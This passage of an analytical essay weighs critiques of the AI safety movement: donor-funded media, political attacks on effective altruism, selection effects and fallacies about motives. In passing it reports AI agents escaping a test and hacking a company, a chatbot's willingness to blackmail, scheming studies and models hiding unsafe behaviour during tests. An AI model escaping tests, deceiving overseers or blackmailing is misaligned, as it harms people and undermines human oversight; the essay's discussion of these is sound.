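Some critics say that the same donors have bought news coverage. Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* objects to grants and fellowships that support reporting on AI at outlets such as NBC News, Bloomberg and the *Guardian*. It argues that readers cannot tell when a story exists because a donor thought it worth funding. Even if editors take no orders from donors, a newsroom given a free reporter on AI safety will publish more stories about AI safety, though every one of them may be accurate. To show that the money also slants the stories, a critic would have to compare grant-funded stories with stories on the same events by reporters without grants.

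Advocates pay for attention on social media too. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley for video creators, who had to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. All the videos on the British nonprofit ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and 2026 got about 8,000 views, while one video it paid another channel to make got 1.6 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 such projects, and its application form mentions a budget of $100,000 a month.

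Money can buy advocates an audience they could not attract alone, but it is less clear whether that audience is persuaded. Hank Green, whose science channel SciShow took ControlAI's sponsorship, told reporters that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who want the public to take AI risk seriously, found that people ranked existential risk lowest among their worries about AI, below lost jobs and damage to relationships.

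Audiences can also push creators to exaggerate, without pressure from donors. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told the Inquirer that his video about a chatbot's willingness to commit blackmail flopped at first. He replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", which he took from a detail in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

### Sacks and the optimism gap

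In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, cited Weiss-Blatt's work and named the supposed network the "Doomer Industrial Complex". He argued that "propaganda money" from effective altruists had turned Americans against AI. As evidence he cited polling in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

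The gap is real, but Sacks needs to show that donors caused it. Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2025 contains the same two figures, along with 40% for Canada and 36% for the Netherlands. Neither country is the main target of Moskovitz's grants, yet people in both were about as wary as Americans. The *Index* also reports that American optimism had risen by four percentage points since 2022. It might have risen faster without the warnings, but if funded warnings were the main influence on American opinion, one would expect optimism to have fallen in those years.

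Other differences between China and the United States could explain much of the gap. Many Chinese adults have seen new technology arrive alongside fast-rising incomes. The Chinese government controls the press and censors what chatbots say about politics, so people hear less criticism of a technology the state promotes. Some may also hesitate to criticise it to a pollster. Online surveys in China tend to reach educated city dwellers, who have more reason than most to be hopeful.

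The poll question was also about benefits and harms in general, so someone who expects AI to take their job would count as a pessimist even if they had never heard of effective altruism. Adelstein made this point to Roytburg, saying that most people worry about cheating, bias and unemployment, not the dangers the billionaires talk about.

In June 2026, after leaving his government post, Sacks offered a different explanation. He blamed the chief executives of AI companies for talking up the technology's enormous risks without explaining its benefits, Fortune (2026) reported. That seems more plausible than his first theory, because Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who don't need grants to speak publicly, reach far more people than any fellowship for video creators.

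### The campaign of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation on X. He wrote that people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". By the next day the post had drawn more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). That weekend Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind voiced support.

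Right-wing users of X soon began to ask whether someone had organised all this. The blogger DataRepublican, who took part, recounts that one of them, Kevin Bass, looked into the funding of nonprofits such as METR, which measures what AI systems can do. As others joined in, they kept finding ties to effective altruism among the people calling for a slowdown. DataRepublican then mapped the movement's network, much as Weiss-Blatt had earlier.

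The Trump administration took up the theme within a week. A Defense Department account posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". In *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, Scribner (2026) reports that Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, traced the push for AI safety to "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Trump called the danger a hoax. He also predicted, according to Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026), that the people who warn about AI would turn out to be working for others who do not have America's interests at heart, but he did not say who those others were.

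In an essay summarised in the Free Press Journal's *'Attempted Coup'*, Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, also accused effective altruists of trying to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans.

Later that month a memo about the movement began to circulate inside the White House. Axios obtained a copy and reported that its author was a political adviser to Trump who does not work for the White House (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*). AFP's description of it as a "White House memo" is therefore misleading.

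The adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Amodei among the people who built the movement's network. The memo listed Amodei's family ties to Karnofsky, who once led Open Philanthropy, under the phrase "The Anthropic knot". The adviser also accused the movement of preferring "foreigners over citizens" and "possible machine minds over Americans", and brought up abortion, veganism and Bankman-Fried without tying any of these directly to Amodei.

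The family ties are public record. Most of the other items are there to make the movement look alien to conservative voters, and have little to do with whether money produced the warnings. One source close to the administration told Curi and Caputo that Amodei embodies a "globalist approach to innovation" at odds with Trump's agenda, which is an objection to his politics. But the hostility isn't only partisan, since a Democratic donor with money in an AI company told them that what effective altruists say about AI safety is "bullshit".

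Anthropic's leaders have mostly responded by distancing themselves from the movement. Like her brother, Daniela Amodei rejects the effective altruist label. She told *Wired* in 2025 that she does not "identify with that terminology", and Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the company, said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". Their denials would be more convincing if Amodei and Askell had addressed the deep ties to the movement that *Time* found among Anthropic's early staff and funders.

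Peter Singer defends the movement itself in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*. He writes that he first thought the Pentagon's slogan was satire. He cites GiveWell's estimate that donations to the charities it recommends will save more than 340,000 lives. He says the quarrel began in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked another company.

That sequence makes it hard to argue that donors staged the events of September. The hack happened, and OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in it. Altman, Musk and Hassabis do not depend on Moskovitz for money. Although paying an investigator is different from causing the hack, donors did help determine who was ready to explain it to the public, because one investigator came from Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving funds.

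The campaign does not seem to have calmed the public. Nolan and Forlini report that in a Politico poll taken after it began, 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz cites figures from the pollster David Shor, in which 64% thought a threat to human survival was at least somewhat likely. But Shor's respondents ranked AI only 22nd of 39 issues in importance, about level with crime.

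### The rival charge

Other critics think the warnings help AI companies. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico in 2023 that experts funded by Open Philanthropy could entrench the biggest companies by pushing for licences. Few firms could meet the requirements, she said, so licensing "concentrates existing monopolies". Like Gebru and Torres, she also feared that talk of extinction would distract from present harms, such as bias and threats to privacy. Rules against those harms would constrain products the companies already sell.

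In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with cigarette makers. In the 1950s, tobacco executives responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies achieve a similar delay by flooding public debate with talk of future dangers.

Andreessen makes a related argument from the other end of politics. His 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* borrows the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "Baptists and bootleggers". Baptists supported Prohibition because they thought alcohol was evil, and bootleggers profited from it by selling illegal alcohol. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are executives who would earn more if regulation shielded them from start-ups and free, open-source models.

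The donors did have links to the companies. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Altman had led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company, the year before. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, and an Open Philanthropy official sat on Anthropic's board.

Moskovitz told Politico that any return on his Anthropic investment would go back into philanthropy. Levine called the idea that money motivated the foundation or its grantees "misguided", and noted that the official on Anthropic's board held no financial interest in the company. Moskovitz's pledge addresses personal greed, but he still has a subtler interest in Anthropic's value, because his foundation can do more if the company is worth more.

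Levine also denied that regulation would help the leading companies. He wrote that rules aimed at the most powerful models would impose costs on OpenAI and Anthropic that smaller developers would avoid. Politico reported that many AI experts disagreed.

The answer depends on how legislators write the rules. Suppose a licence costs $20 million. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on the licence, while a start-up with $20 million would have to spend all of its revenue. If the law exempts the start-up because its models are less dangerous, Levine is right. But the exemption would end once the start-up built a model good enough to compete with the leaders, and then Raji would be right.

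Anthropic's position has changed. In June 2023 its co-founder Jack Clark wrote that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that three years later the company proposed giving the government the power to block any of the most capable models, known as frontier models, that failed independent safety tests. The proposed penalties would rise with a company's global revenue and so fall hardest on large firms, but the tests could still delay a new competitor. Anthropic says that good governance requires more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself.

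### Do donors hold the industry back or help it?

Sacks says that donors are holding the AI industry back, while Raji and Kayser-Bril think that the warnings protect it. AI companies should be fighting the people who issue warnings if Sacks is right, and encouraging them if Raji and Kayser-Bril are.

AI companies have both supported and opposed strict regulation. In 2023, when Altman was urging Congress to adopt licences, the charge that warnings protect the industry fitted OpenAI fairly well. By 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was one of the main donors to a campaign against strict regulation, and Anthropic was funding the opposing campaign. If warnings reliably protected the leading laboratories, Brockman's donations would be working against OpenAI's interests.

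Mowshowitz, who has long warned about AI, argues that companies discourage current employees from speaking about extinction and would not do so if the subject were good marketing. This is evidence against the crudest version of the hype theory. But a company might discourage its engineers from such talk and still welcome it from its chief executive, who, unlike them, can follow it with a promise of safety.

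The two charges are easier to reconcile if they concern different companies. Strict rules could slow the industry as a whole and still help Anthropic against its rivals, as the super PACs opposed to regulation allege. (Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections.) Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and criticises its safety practices, told the Inquirer that advocates are not trying to help the laboratories, but that many risk being "too cozy" with the companies and too reluctant to propose measures that would hurt them.

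Anthropic's wealth could soon make that problem worse. The Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine*, a report by opponents of the movement, points out that the company's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Pirate Wires (2026) estimates that stock-market listings by OpenAI and Anthropic could release well over $100 billion for philanthropy. Groups that judge Anthropic's safety might then depend on people Anthropic made rich. Future donations can't explain existing fears, but they would be a good reason to scrutinize such groups' later verdicts on Anthropic.

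### The money against regulation

Opponents of strict regulation have large interests of their own. Their main super PAC, Leading the Future, raised $125 million in 2025 and had passed $140 million by April 2026, according to Blaze Media's *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms*. Its backers include Brockman, Andreessen's venture capital firm, and Palantir CEO Alex Karp, as Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered* reports. On the other side, Public First Action had raised $80 million by September, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

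Comparing these sums with Coefficient Giving's larger AI budget is misleading, because much of the foundation's money pays for research and training, while the super PACs spend theirs to win elections.

Opponents of regulation also use the methods they accuse effective altruists of using. Build American AI, a nonprofit tied to Leading the Future, paid for a social media campaign in which marketing agencies offered influencers $5,000 per TikTok video about the threat of Chinese technology. *Wired* uncovered the campaign, and The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ* summarises its findings. OpenAI and Palantir said they had not funded the group. Lorenz and Johnston, in *A Pro-AI Super PAC’s Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, link the same network to accounts that posed as ordinary users and mocked "doomers". Part of their evidence is that one account appeared ten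 days after Build American AI filed its incorporation papers.

Sacks also has a financial interest in AI. In November 2025 the *New York Times* counted 708 technology investments in his portfolio, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. According to a magazine profile reposted on *Strategic Initiatives*, he "went to Washington on behalf of business, including his own". Sacks denies any conflict of interest. Since leaving his White House post he has launched an AI super PAC. If Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic is a reason to be wary of the people he funds, Sacks's investments are a reason to be wary of Sacks, and perhaps a stronger one, since he has not promised to give the proceeds away.

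The 2026 elections gave some indication of what such money can achieve. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) relays spending figures from *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), published in The Intercept. The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York. Bores lost in June and said afterwards that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

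The networks then grew cautious, and by late October only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Most of the Republicans the networks backed lost anyway, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First called the result "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, though midterm voters often turn against the president's party for reasons unrelated to AI.

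## The charge that the community filters its own evidence

A group can arrive at a biased view even if nobody in it lies, is paid for their opinions or follows an ideology. People who find an argument convincing are more likely to join the group that makes it than people who find it weak. This is a selection effect, a distortion caused by who enters a group or which arguments get heard. Critics who apply the idea to AI safety don't have to doubt anyone's sincerity, so their charge is harder to dismiss than claims about cults or propaganda money.

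### How a community comes to agree

In *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Ahmed, Jaźwińska and three colleagues, all then at Princeton, argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. The paper appeared in the same issue of *First Monday* as Gebru and Torres's.

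Shazeda Ahmed explains in *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink that, to see who did AI safety work, they first looked at what Bankman-Fried's Future Fund was paying for. They then analysed four of the community's activities: building a community online through forums and careers advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other.

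The community could come to filter its own evidence in several ways. On its forums, people post research that no journal has reviewed, and others quickly build on it. 80,000 Hours, a careers service that grew out of effective altruism, lists jobs that it thinks could reduce the danger from AI, at employers including OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government. People who argue about whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2040 can come to take its arrival for granted. Prize competitions draw newcomers towards the questions their judges care about.

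Ahmed and colleagues illustrate the path with an imaginary student. She worries about the ethics of the technology she is learning to build, so she joins a campus group that reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. She debates on the forums, decides to work on the risks of AI and takes a job building language models at a technology company. In the evenings she reads safety research on the same forums. Almost everything she reads about AI comes from people who took the same path, though nobody deceives her.

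Ahmed told Overthink that most of the people she interviewed were "very earnest", and that not all considered themselves effective altruists. She had also met people who wore the movement's merchandise and said they just liked the community. Someone who joined for the community might find it hard to leave over a disagreement about machine learning.

The paper's stated aim was to describe this one community, and it deliberately did not examine others in depth. It therefore cannot show whether the AI safety community filters its evidence more than other fields do, or whether any such filtering makes its conclusions less accurate.

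The special issue also had filters. Co-editor Jenna Burrell told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she had asked around for papers about power that had not found a publisher, and that the contributors then reviewed one another's work. Her co-editor, Jacob Metcalf, said that earlier reviewers had often found the papers too negative about the AI community. Those reviewers may have been defensive, but authors who share a complaint and review one another's work are open to the same objection as believers who comment on one another's forum posts.

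### Doubts from inside the movement

Linch Zhang, an effective altruist, had raised a similar worry on the EA Forum in 2021. *The Motivated Reasoning Critique of Effective Altruism* starts from the fact that motivated reasoning, or weighing evidence to reach the conclusion one wants, is common in general. Zhang argued that it does more damage when people also choose which arguments to make, and that effective altruists have no special protection from it.

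Suppose a charity's own staff estimate how much good it does. They may be honest about every number, but they will probably check a disappointing result for mistakes more carefully than a flattering one. If they correct only the errors that made the charity look bad, the final estimate will be too high.

Zhang called his case "half-baked at best" and warned that he had looked for examples because he wanted to find them. He thought they showed that some motivated reasoning occurs in the movement, but not how much. A year later he added that he had treated effective altruists as a single body, when a small core makes most of the important decisions and had made very few of the decisions he criticised.

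Zhang was writing about the whole movement, but the problem is probably worse for work on AI, because researchers can't catch an overestimate by counting deaths, as they can with bednets.

### Who joins and who leaves

Suppose 1,000 people hear the argument that advanced AI may kill everyone. The 100 who find it most persuasive put the chance of catastrophe at 55%, on average, and go to work in AI safety. The other 900 put it at 5%, on average, and work on other things. The average across all 1,000 people is 10%, but a survey of the field would find 55%. A larger or more careful survey of the field would not fix this, because it would still leave out the other 900.

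The 100 may be right because they understood the argument better than the others. But the same gap can appear when all 1,000 people are equally able. If each person's estimate is the true figure plus a random error, the people who join will mostly be those who overestimated. Oil companies face this problem when they bid for drilling rights, because the winner is often the company that most overestimated the amount of oil.

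Departures can widen the gap. If a group starts with 50 confident members and 50 doubtful ones, and 5% of the confident and 20% of the doubtful leave each year, about 39 confident members and 16 doubtful ones remain after five years. The confident share rises from 50% to 70% without anyone changing their mind, but an outsider might think the evidence had grown stronger.

Recruiters can add to the effect by looking for people like themselves. *Now What?*, a LessWrong post about bringing people into AI safety, describes a "classic EA pyramid scheme argument" that someone who brings in two people like themselves has doubled their impact. The post points out that if everyone followed this advice, nobody would be left to do the research. People who resemble the recruiter are also likely to share the recruiter's blind spots.

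The community does draw on a narrow range of people. Ahmed and her colleagues found that many had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and some had studied philosophy or physics. *From Paperclips to Bombs*, a study of how LessWrong users discuss AI risk, reports that 56.5% of the site's members work in computing and 67.1% are atheists. It also gives their average IQ as 134, but only a quarter of respondents supplied a score, and people with high scores have more reason to report them.

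To hear from both sides, a researcher has to recruit both. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project that brought together 22 forecasters and subject experts who disagreed about the danger. Such a group cannot show how common each view is, but it includes people who heard the argument and were not persuaded.

### Which arguments get written down

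Someone who accepts the argument for AI risk may get a job developing the argument, while someone who rejects it usually has other work to do and nobody to pay for the months a careful rebuttal could take. After ten years, a newcomer might find 100 essays in favour and ten against, and would have no way of knowing how many able people had found the argument weak and written nothing.

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that until quite recently most academics wrote off AI safety as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compares their suspicion to what people feel towards someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Because suspicion is not a counterargument, believers had little to answer and sceptics never had to test their own view.

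Experimenters also choose what to publish, and a model that deceives its developers may seem more worth writing up than one that follows instructions in 1,000 trials. Transformer quotes researchers who worry about studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly works against the people in charge of it. They fear that these studies could repeat a mistake made 50 years ago, when scientists who hoped to find language in apes read too much into the animals' behaviour. They also note that a small, tight-knit group wrote most of the papers that claim to find scheming.

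Even a favourable safety result, once published, may not reassure anyone. Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University warns that an advanced model may hide unsafe behaviour during a test, so that "an apparent pass may itself be evidence of deceptive alignment". This is possible, but a researcher who would be more worried after either result is not using the test to learn anything. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is deceptive, and would raise this to 50% if the model failed her test. If she expects it to fail one time in four, a pass must lower her estimate to 10%, because her estimates after a pass and a fail, weighted by how likely each result is, must average 20%.

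Outside reviewers could catch such mistakes, but much of the field doesn't use them. The philosopher David Thorstad, who writes the blog *Reflective Altruism*, has criticised effective altruists for relying on forum posts and reports that never went through academic peer review. People in the field say peer review is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which "at the frontier is like three years in the rest of the world".

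Some AI safety researchers outside academia gave Krueger a less flattering reason for not publishing in the usual places: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. But AI researchers of every kind now post papers online before review, and overworked reviewers at the big conferences increasingly hand the work to ChatGPT, so AI safety researchers give up less than it may seem by not publishing there. They do lose readers who have no prior sympathy with their argument and have to go through it anyway.

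In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) tried to measure how often such work is independently checked. Nine of the papers discussed their own limitations seriously, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its central claim. The sample is very small, and Navaie classified every paper himself. The missing checks could also hide errors that understate risk as well as errors that overstate it. Navaie worries most that researchers will wrongly declare a system safe.

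Staff at AI companies can face pressure to favour good news. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that staff faced "a much, much lower bar" for publishing claims about how good AI would be than for discussing its downsides. Nobody has measured whether such pressure affects the evidence the public sees more than any preference for bad news in the community does.

### Careers that rest on the premise

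A person whose job depends on a belief has reasons to keep it that are unrelated to evidence. A researcher with a grant to stop AI systems from deceiving their developers might begin to suspect, partway through, that ordinary engineering will solve the problem. If she said so, she would be arguing that her job is unnecessary. She may also upset her friends, because AI safety researchers in the Bay Area often live, work and go out with one another.

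People also move between the groups that fund, recruit and do research. METR has hired people who used to work at Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours. Transformer reports that people in the field generally seem to act in good faith, but a sincere person can still find it hard to tell a former employer that now funds their work that the premise of a grant is wrong.

Status works similarly. To join the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, a researcher must earn "significant trust" from existing members, for example by posting excellent work on alignment to LessWrong. Working on alignment professionally is not enough. If the internal scoring system worked as Carla Cremer described, effective altruists also gained standing just by choosing to work on AGI safety.

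It is easier to show that these incentives affect people's choice of research than their beliefs about how dangerous AI is. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, quickly became fashionable. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, blamed "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe observed that students needed advisers, funders needed grantees, and there was free pizza. But a researcher can adopt a fashionable method to get a grant without changing her mind about how dangerous AI is.

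The pressure also varies by job. Ahmed told Overthink that someone working on alignment at Anthropic might earn $400,000. An engineer with those skills who stopped believing in the danger could probably earn as much by building AI systems, so she has little financial reason to pretend she still believes in it. A campus organiser or a specialist in forecasting catastrophe would find it harder to get another job. The careers argument therefore applies more to the people who recruit and advise others than to the field's best-paid engineers.

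### Many opinions from a few people

Everyone relies on other people for most of what they believe, which is sensible but makes a head count misleading. Suppose a pollster asks 100 people in AI safety for the probability of catastrophe. Five have worked through the argument, and the other 95 repeat the average of those five. If independent estimates typically differ from the average by 20 percentage points, an average of 100 of them would typically be off by 2 points, and an average of five by about 9. The poll therefore provides only as much information as asking five people.

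Much of the community did learn the argument from the same few writers. Ahmed describes a small canon that includes Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. According to Transformer, many of the most prominent AI safety researchers say Yudkowsky's writings, including his Harry Potter fan fiction, helped them decide to enter the field.

The design of LessWrong can make some opinions count for more than others. As *From Paperclips to Bombs* explains, moderators check every newcomer's first contribution, and users vote posts and comments up or down. A user's vote carries more weight as they build up a record on the site. This keeps out spam and careless writing, but it also gives people who please established members more say over which posts others see.

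Outsiders may not realise how many opinions have a common source. Ahmed told Hendrix that she and her colleagues had seen forum users suggest leaving out or playing down a project's connection to effective altruism. A reader unaware of the connection could treat two projects as independent confirmation of each other when the people behind them learned from the same books.

The five people in the example may still be right. If they reasoned well, the other 95 did better to trust them than to guess. The pollster's mistake is to treat the agreement of the 95 as further evidence.

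### What defenders can reply

Every specialty attracts people who already hold certain beliefs about its subject. Few people train as theologians without some religious belief, and few become climate scientists if they think the climate is unimportant. If this selection alone discredited a field, hardly any experts could be trusted. Despite its criticism, Transformer accepts that gatekeeping and tribalism are common side effects of expertise in any field.

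The comparison with theology does not help the defence much. Most philosophers who specialise in religion believe in God and most other philosophers do not, so an outsider has good reason not to decide whether God exists by polling the specialists. Climate science is in a stronger position because people who never chose to enter the field can check its claims. Any competent physicist can test how carbon dioxide absorbs heat, and thermometers give the same reading whatever their users believe.

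Outsiders can check AI safety's claims about existing systems in a similar way. Anyone with access to a model can repeat an experiment in which it deceived its developers. But many people enter the field because of the claim that a much more capable system would escape human control, and no one can yet test that claim by experiment.

Another reply is that the community pays for criticism. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer, which published the article on the field's insularity, and it has also funded prize contests for contrary arguments. In an EA Forum comment on the results of one contest, Sanders was disappointed that about five of the six winning essays were about AI risk rather than the contest's other subject, whether transformative AI would arrive by 2043.

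Paying for criticism shows that the community is willing to hear some of it. But the article in Transformer recommends that AI safety researchers engage with outsiders so that the field can earn their trust, and does not argue that the danger is imaginary. A critic who thinks the whole field rests on a mistake is less likely to apply for its funding. Publishing criticism also does not mean that anyone acts on it. A year after his post, Zhang knew of no useful result from it.

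Disagreement among members is better evidence against the charge. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but the interviewer met more opposition to such views than expected. The field seemed more divided on important questions than an outsider might think. That would be surprising if members only repeated what a few leaders say, although the 17 experts may not be typical of the field.

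But disagreement inside the field does not show what people outside it think. In the example of the 1,000 listeners, the 100 who joined could give estimates from 20% to 90% and still average 55%, while most of the other 900 stayed near 5%. To find out how much selection affects the field's view of the danger, someone would have to interview people who understood the argument but did not join.

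## The reply that origins do not settle truth

Interviews with people who heard the argument for AI risk and were not persuaded would help explain why opinions differ, but they would not show whether AI is dangerous. Defenders of the AI safety community say that none of the charges against the community show this either. Matthew Adelstein, for example, told Roytburg that the fact that some wealthy people take a risk seriously "isn't an argument against it".

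### Fallacies about the speaker

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of treating the origin of a belief as settling whether it is true. The name is usually credited to the philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel, who warned in *An Introduction to Logic and Scientific Method* (1934) against letting the history of a science or an institution replace an analysis of its logic. The chemist August Kekulé, for example, said he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. The dream is no reason to accept or reject the structure, which chemists accepted because it correctly predicted how many variants of benzene they could make.

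An *ad hominem* argument attacks the person making a claim instead of the claim. Hans Hansen's article "Fallacies" in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* describes an abusive form, in which a critic rejects a view because the person who holds it has some bad quality, and a circumstantial form, in which the critic points to the person's interests or affiliations. Dismissing a warning about AI because the speaker is arrogant is an example of the abusive form, and dismissing it because Moskovitz pays the speaker's salary is an example of the circumstantial form.

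The logician Douglas Walton, in *Ad Hominem Arguments* (1998), uses "circumstantial" more narrowly, for the complaint that a speaker's conduct does not match their words, and treats financial interest separately as bias. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* makes a circumstantial complaint in Walton's sense when it observes that most technologists who predict doom "go right on working" at AI companies. That is a fair reason to wonder whether they mean it, but their predictions could still be correct, just as a doctor who drinks too much can be right that alcohol damages the liver.

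Walton also discusses poisoning the well, in which a critic discredits a speaker in advance so that nothing they say counts. John Henry Newman complained in 1864 that Charles Kingsley had done this to him by suggesting that Catholic priests did not value truth, which would make any denial from a priest sound like another lie. A critic would do the same to effective altruists by claiming that they will lie whenever the expected benefits are large enough, and then treating every denial as a calculated lie.

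In 1941, C. S. Lewis named a related habit Bulverism, after a character he invented called Ezekiel Bulver. At the age of five, Bulver hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. Bulver's mother replies that her husband says so only because he is a man. The boy concludes that people can simply assume an opponent is wrong and explain how he came to be so silly, without refuting him.

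Lewis accepted explaining why people make mistakes, but only after someone has shown that they are mistakes. Suppose a man believes he has plenty of money in the bank and a friend suspects wishful thinking. The friend has to check the accounts. If the man does have the money, the suspicion was a waste of time, but if he doesn't, it may be worth asking why he believed he did.

### The missing premise

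The charge that donors manufactured the alarm is a refutation of the risk claim only if it runs something like this:

- (D1) A few wealthy donors pay for most of the warnings about advanced AI.
- (D2) *Missing premise:* if a few wealthy donors pay for most of the warnings about a danger, the danger is not real.
- (D3) Therefore the danger from advanced AI is not real.

The charge about ideology needs the same kind of help:

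- (I1) The belief that AI may escape human control grew out of an ideology with roots in eugenics and a longing for salvation.
- (I2) *Missing premise:* any belief that grew out of such an ideology is false.
- (I3) Therefore the belief that AI may escape human control is false.

Each argument is valid once its missing premise is added, but hardly anyone would accept either premise if they saw it written down. The Gates Foundation funds a great deal of malaria research and advocacy, and it is still true that malaria kills about 600,000 people a year. Francis Galton worked out correlation and regression while studying heredity, and statisticians who despise his eugenics use both every day.

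A general rule that would support both premises is that a belief is false whenever the people who spread it gain from it. This rule leads to a contradiction. It implies that AI is safe, because AI safety researchers gain from the belief that AI is dangerous, but it also implies that AI is dangerous, because Sacks and Andreessen gain from the belief that AI is safe.

Judging arguments rather than motives also has practical advantages. Anyone can reread an argument, but nobody can observe Yudkowsky's or Sacks's motives, and a clever opponent can always think of another discreditable reason for what they say. A disreputable group may also be right about a danger, and people who ignore it because of the group's conduct will then suffer along with everyone else.

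Few critics state D3 or I3 outright. More often, readers are left with the fallacy as an impression, without critics defending it as a conclusion. Sacks's claim that donors had turned Americans against AI was about public opinion, and it could be true even if AI were extremely dangerous. Gebru and Torres do not conclude that AI is safe. Trump came closest to the full inference when he called the danger a hoax and predicted that the people warning about it would turn out to be working for others.

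None of the five premises of the risk argument refers to effective altruism. A long plateau in AI progress would count against premise 1. A treaty that kept people in charge of important decisions would count against premise 2. A training method that reliably produced the intended goals would count against premise 3, evidence that capable systems accept correction would count against premise 4, and monitoring that caught every failure early would count against premise 5. Researchers could establish any of these without knowing about the movement.

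### Pinker and Alexander

In the autumn of 2026 Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander set out to discuss these premises, but ended up arguing about whether one of them had addressed the premises at all. Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, has doubted AI doomsday scenarios in print since his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018). Alexander is a psychiatrist whose blog, *Astral Codex Ten*, has a large following among rationalists. He also co-wrote *AI 2027*, a forecast with one ending in which a superintelligent AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) says Alexander has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three.

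On 20 September Alexander told Pinker on X that he had done "enough calling us paranoid and preposterous" and challenged him to a public debate. Pinker (2026) set out his case in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* but declined the debate, because he thinks that debates with an audience vote reward zingers and dominance. Alexander answered with his own open letter, and Pinker replied again in November, at much greater length.

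They disagree mainly about intelligence. In a passage that Alexander quotes, Pinker objects that doomsday scenarios treat intelligence as an amount of power that can be extrapolated from animals to dull humans, smart humans and finally an all-knowing machine. He sees any intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

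Alexander replies that he needs only the everyday comparison by which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 and GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6. He says nobody has a compelling argument for expecting progress to stop just short of human level. He cites research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variance in AI models' benchmark scores. This means the models that translate best also tend to be the best at writing sonnets and software. He accepts that models are still uneven, but argues that if they keep improving, they should eventually overtake people even at the things they do relatively badly.

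He also compares Pinker's objection to a 2017 spoof paper in which Garfinkel and colleagues argued that no machine could ever be larger than a human. They reasoned that size has many dimensions, since a snake can be very long but only a few inches tall, yet a cruise ship is still bigger than a person.

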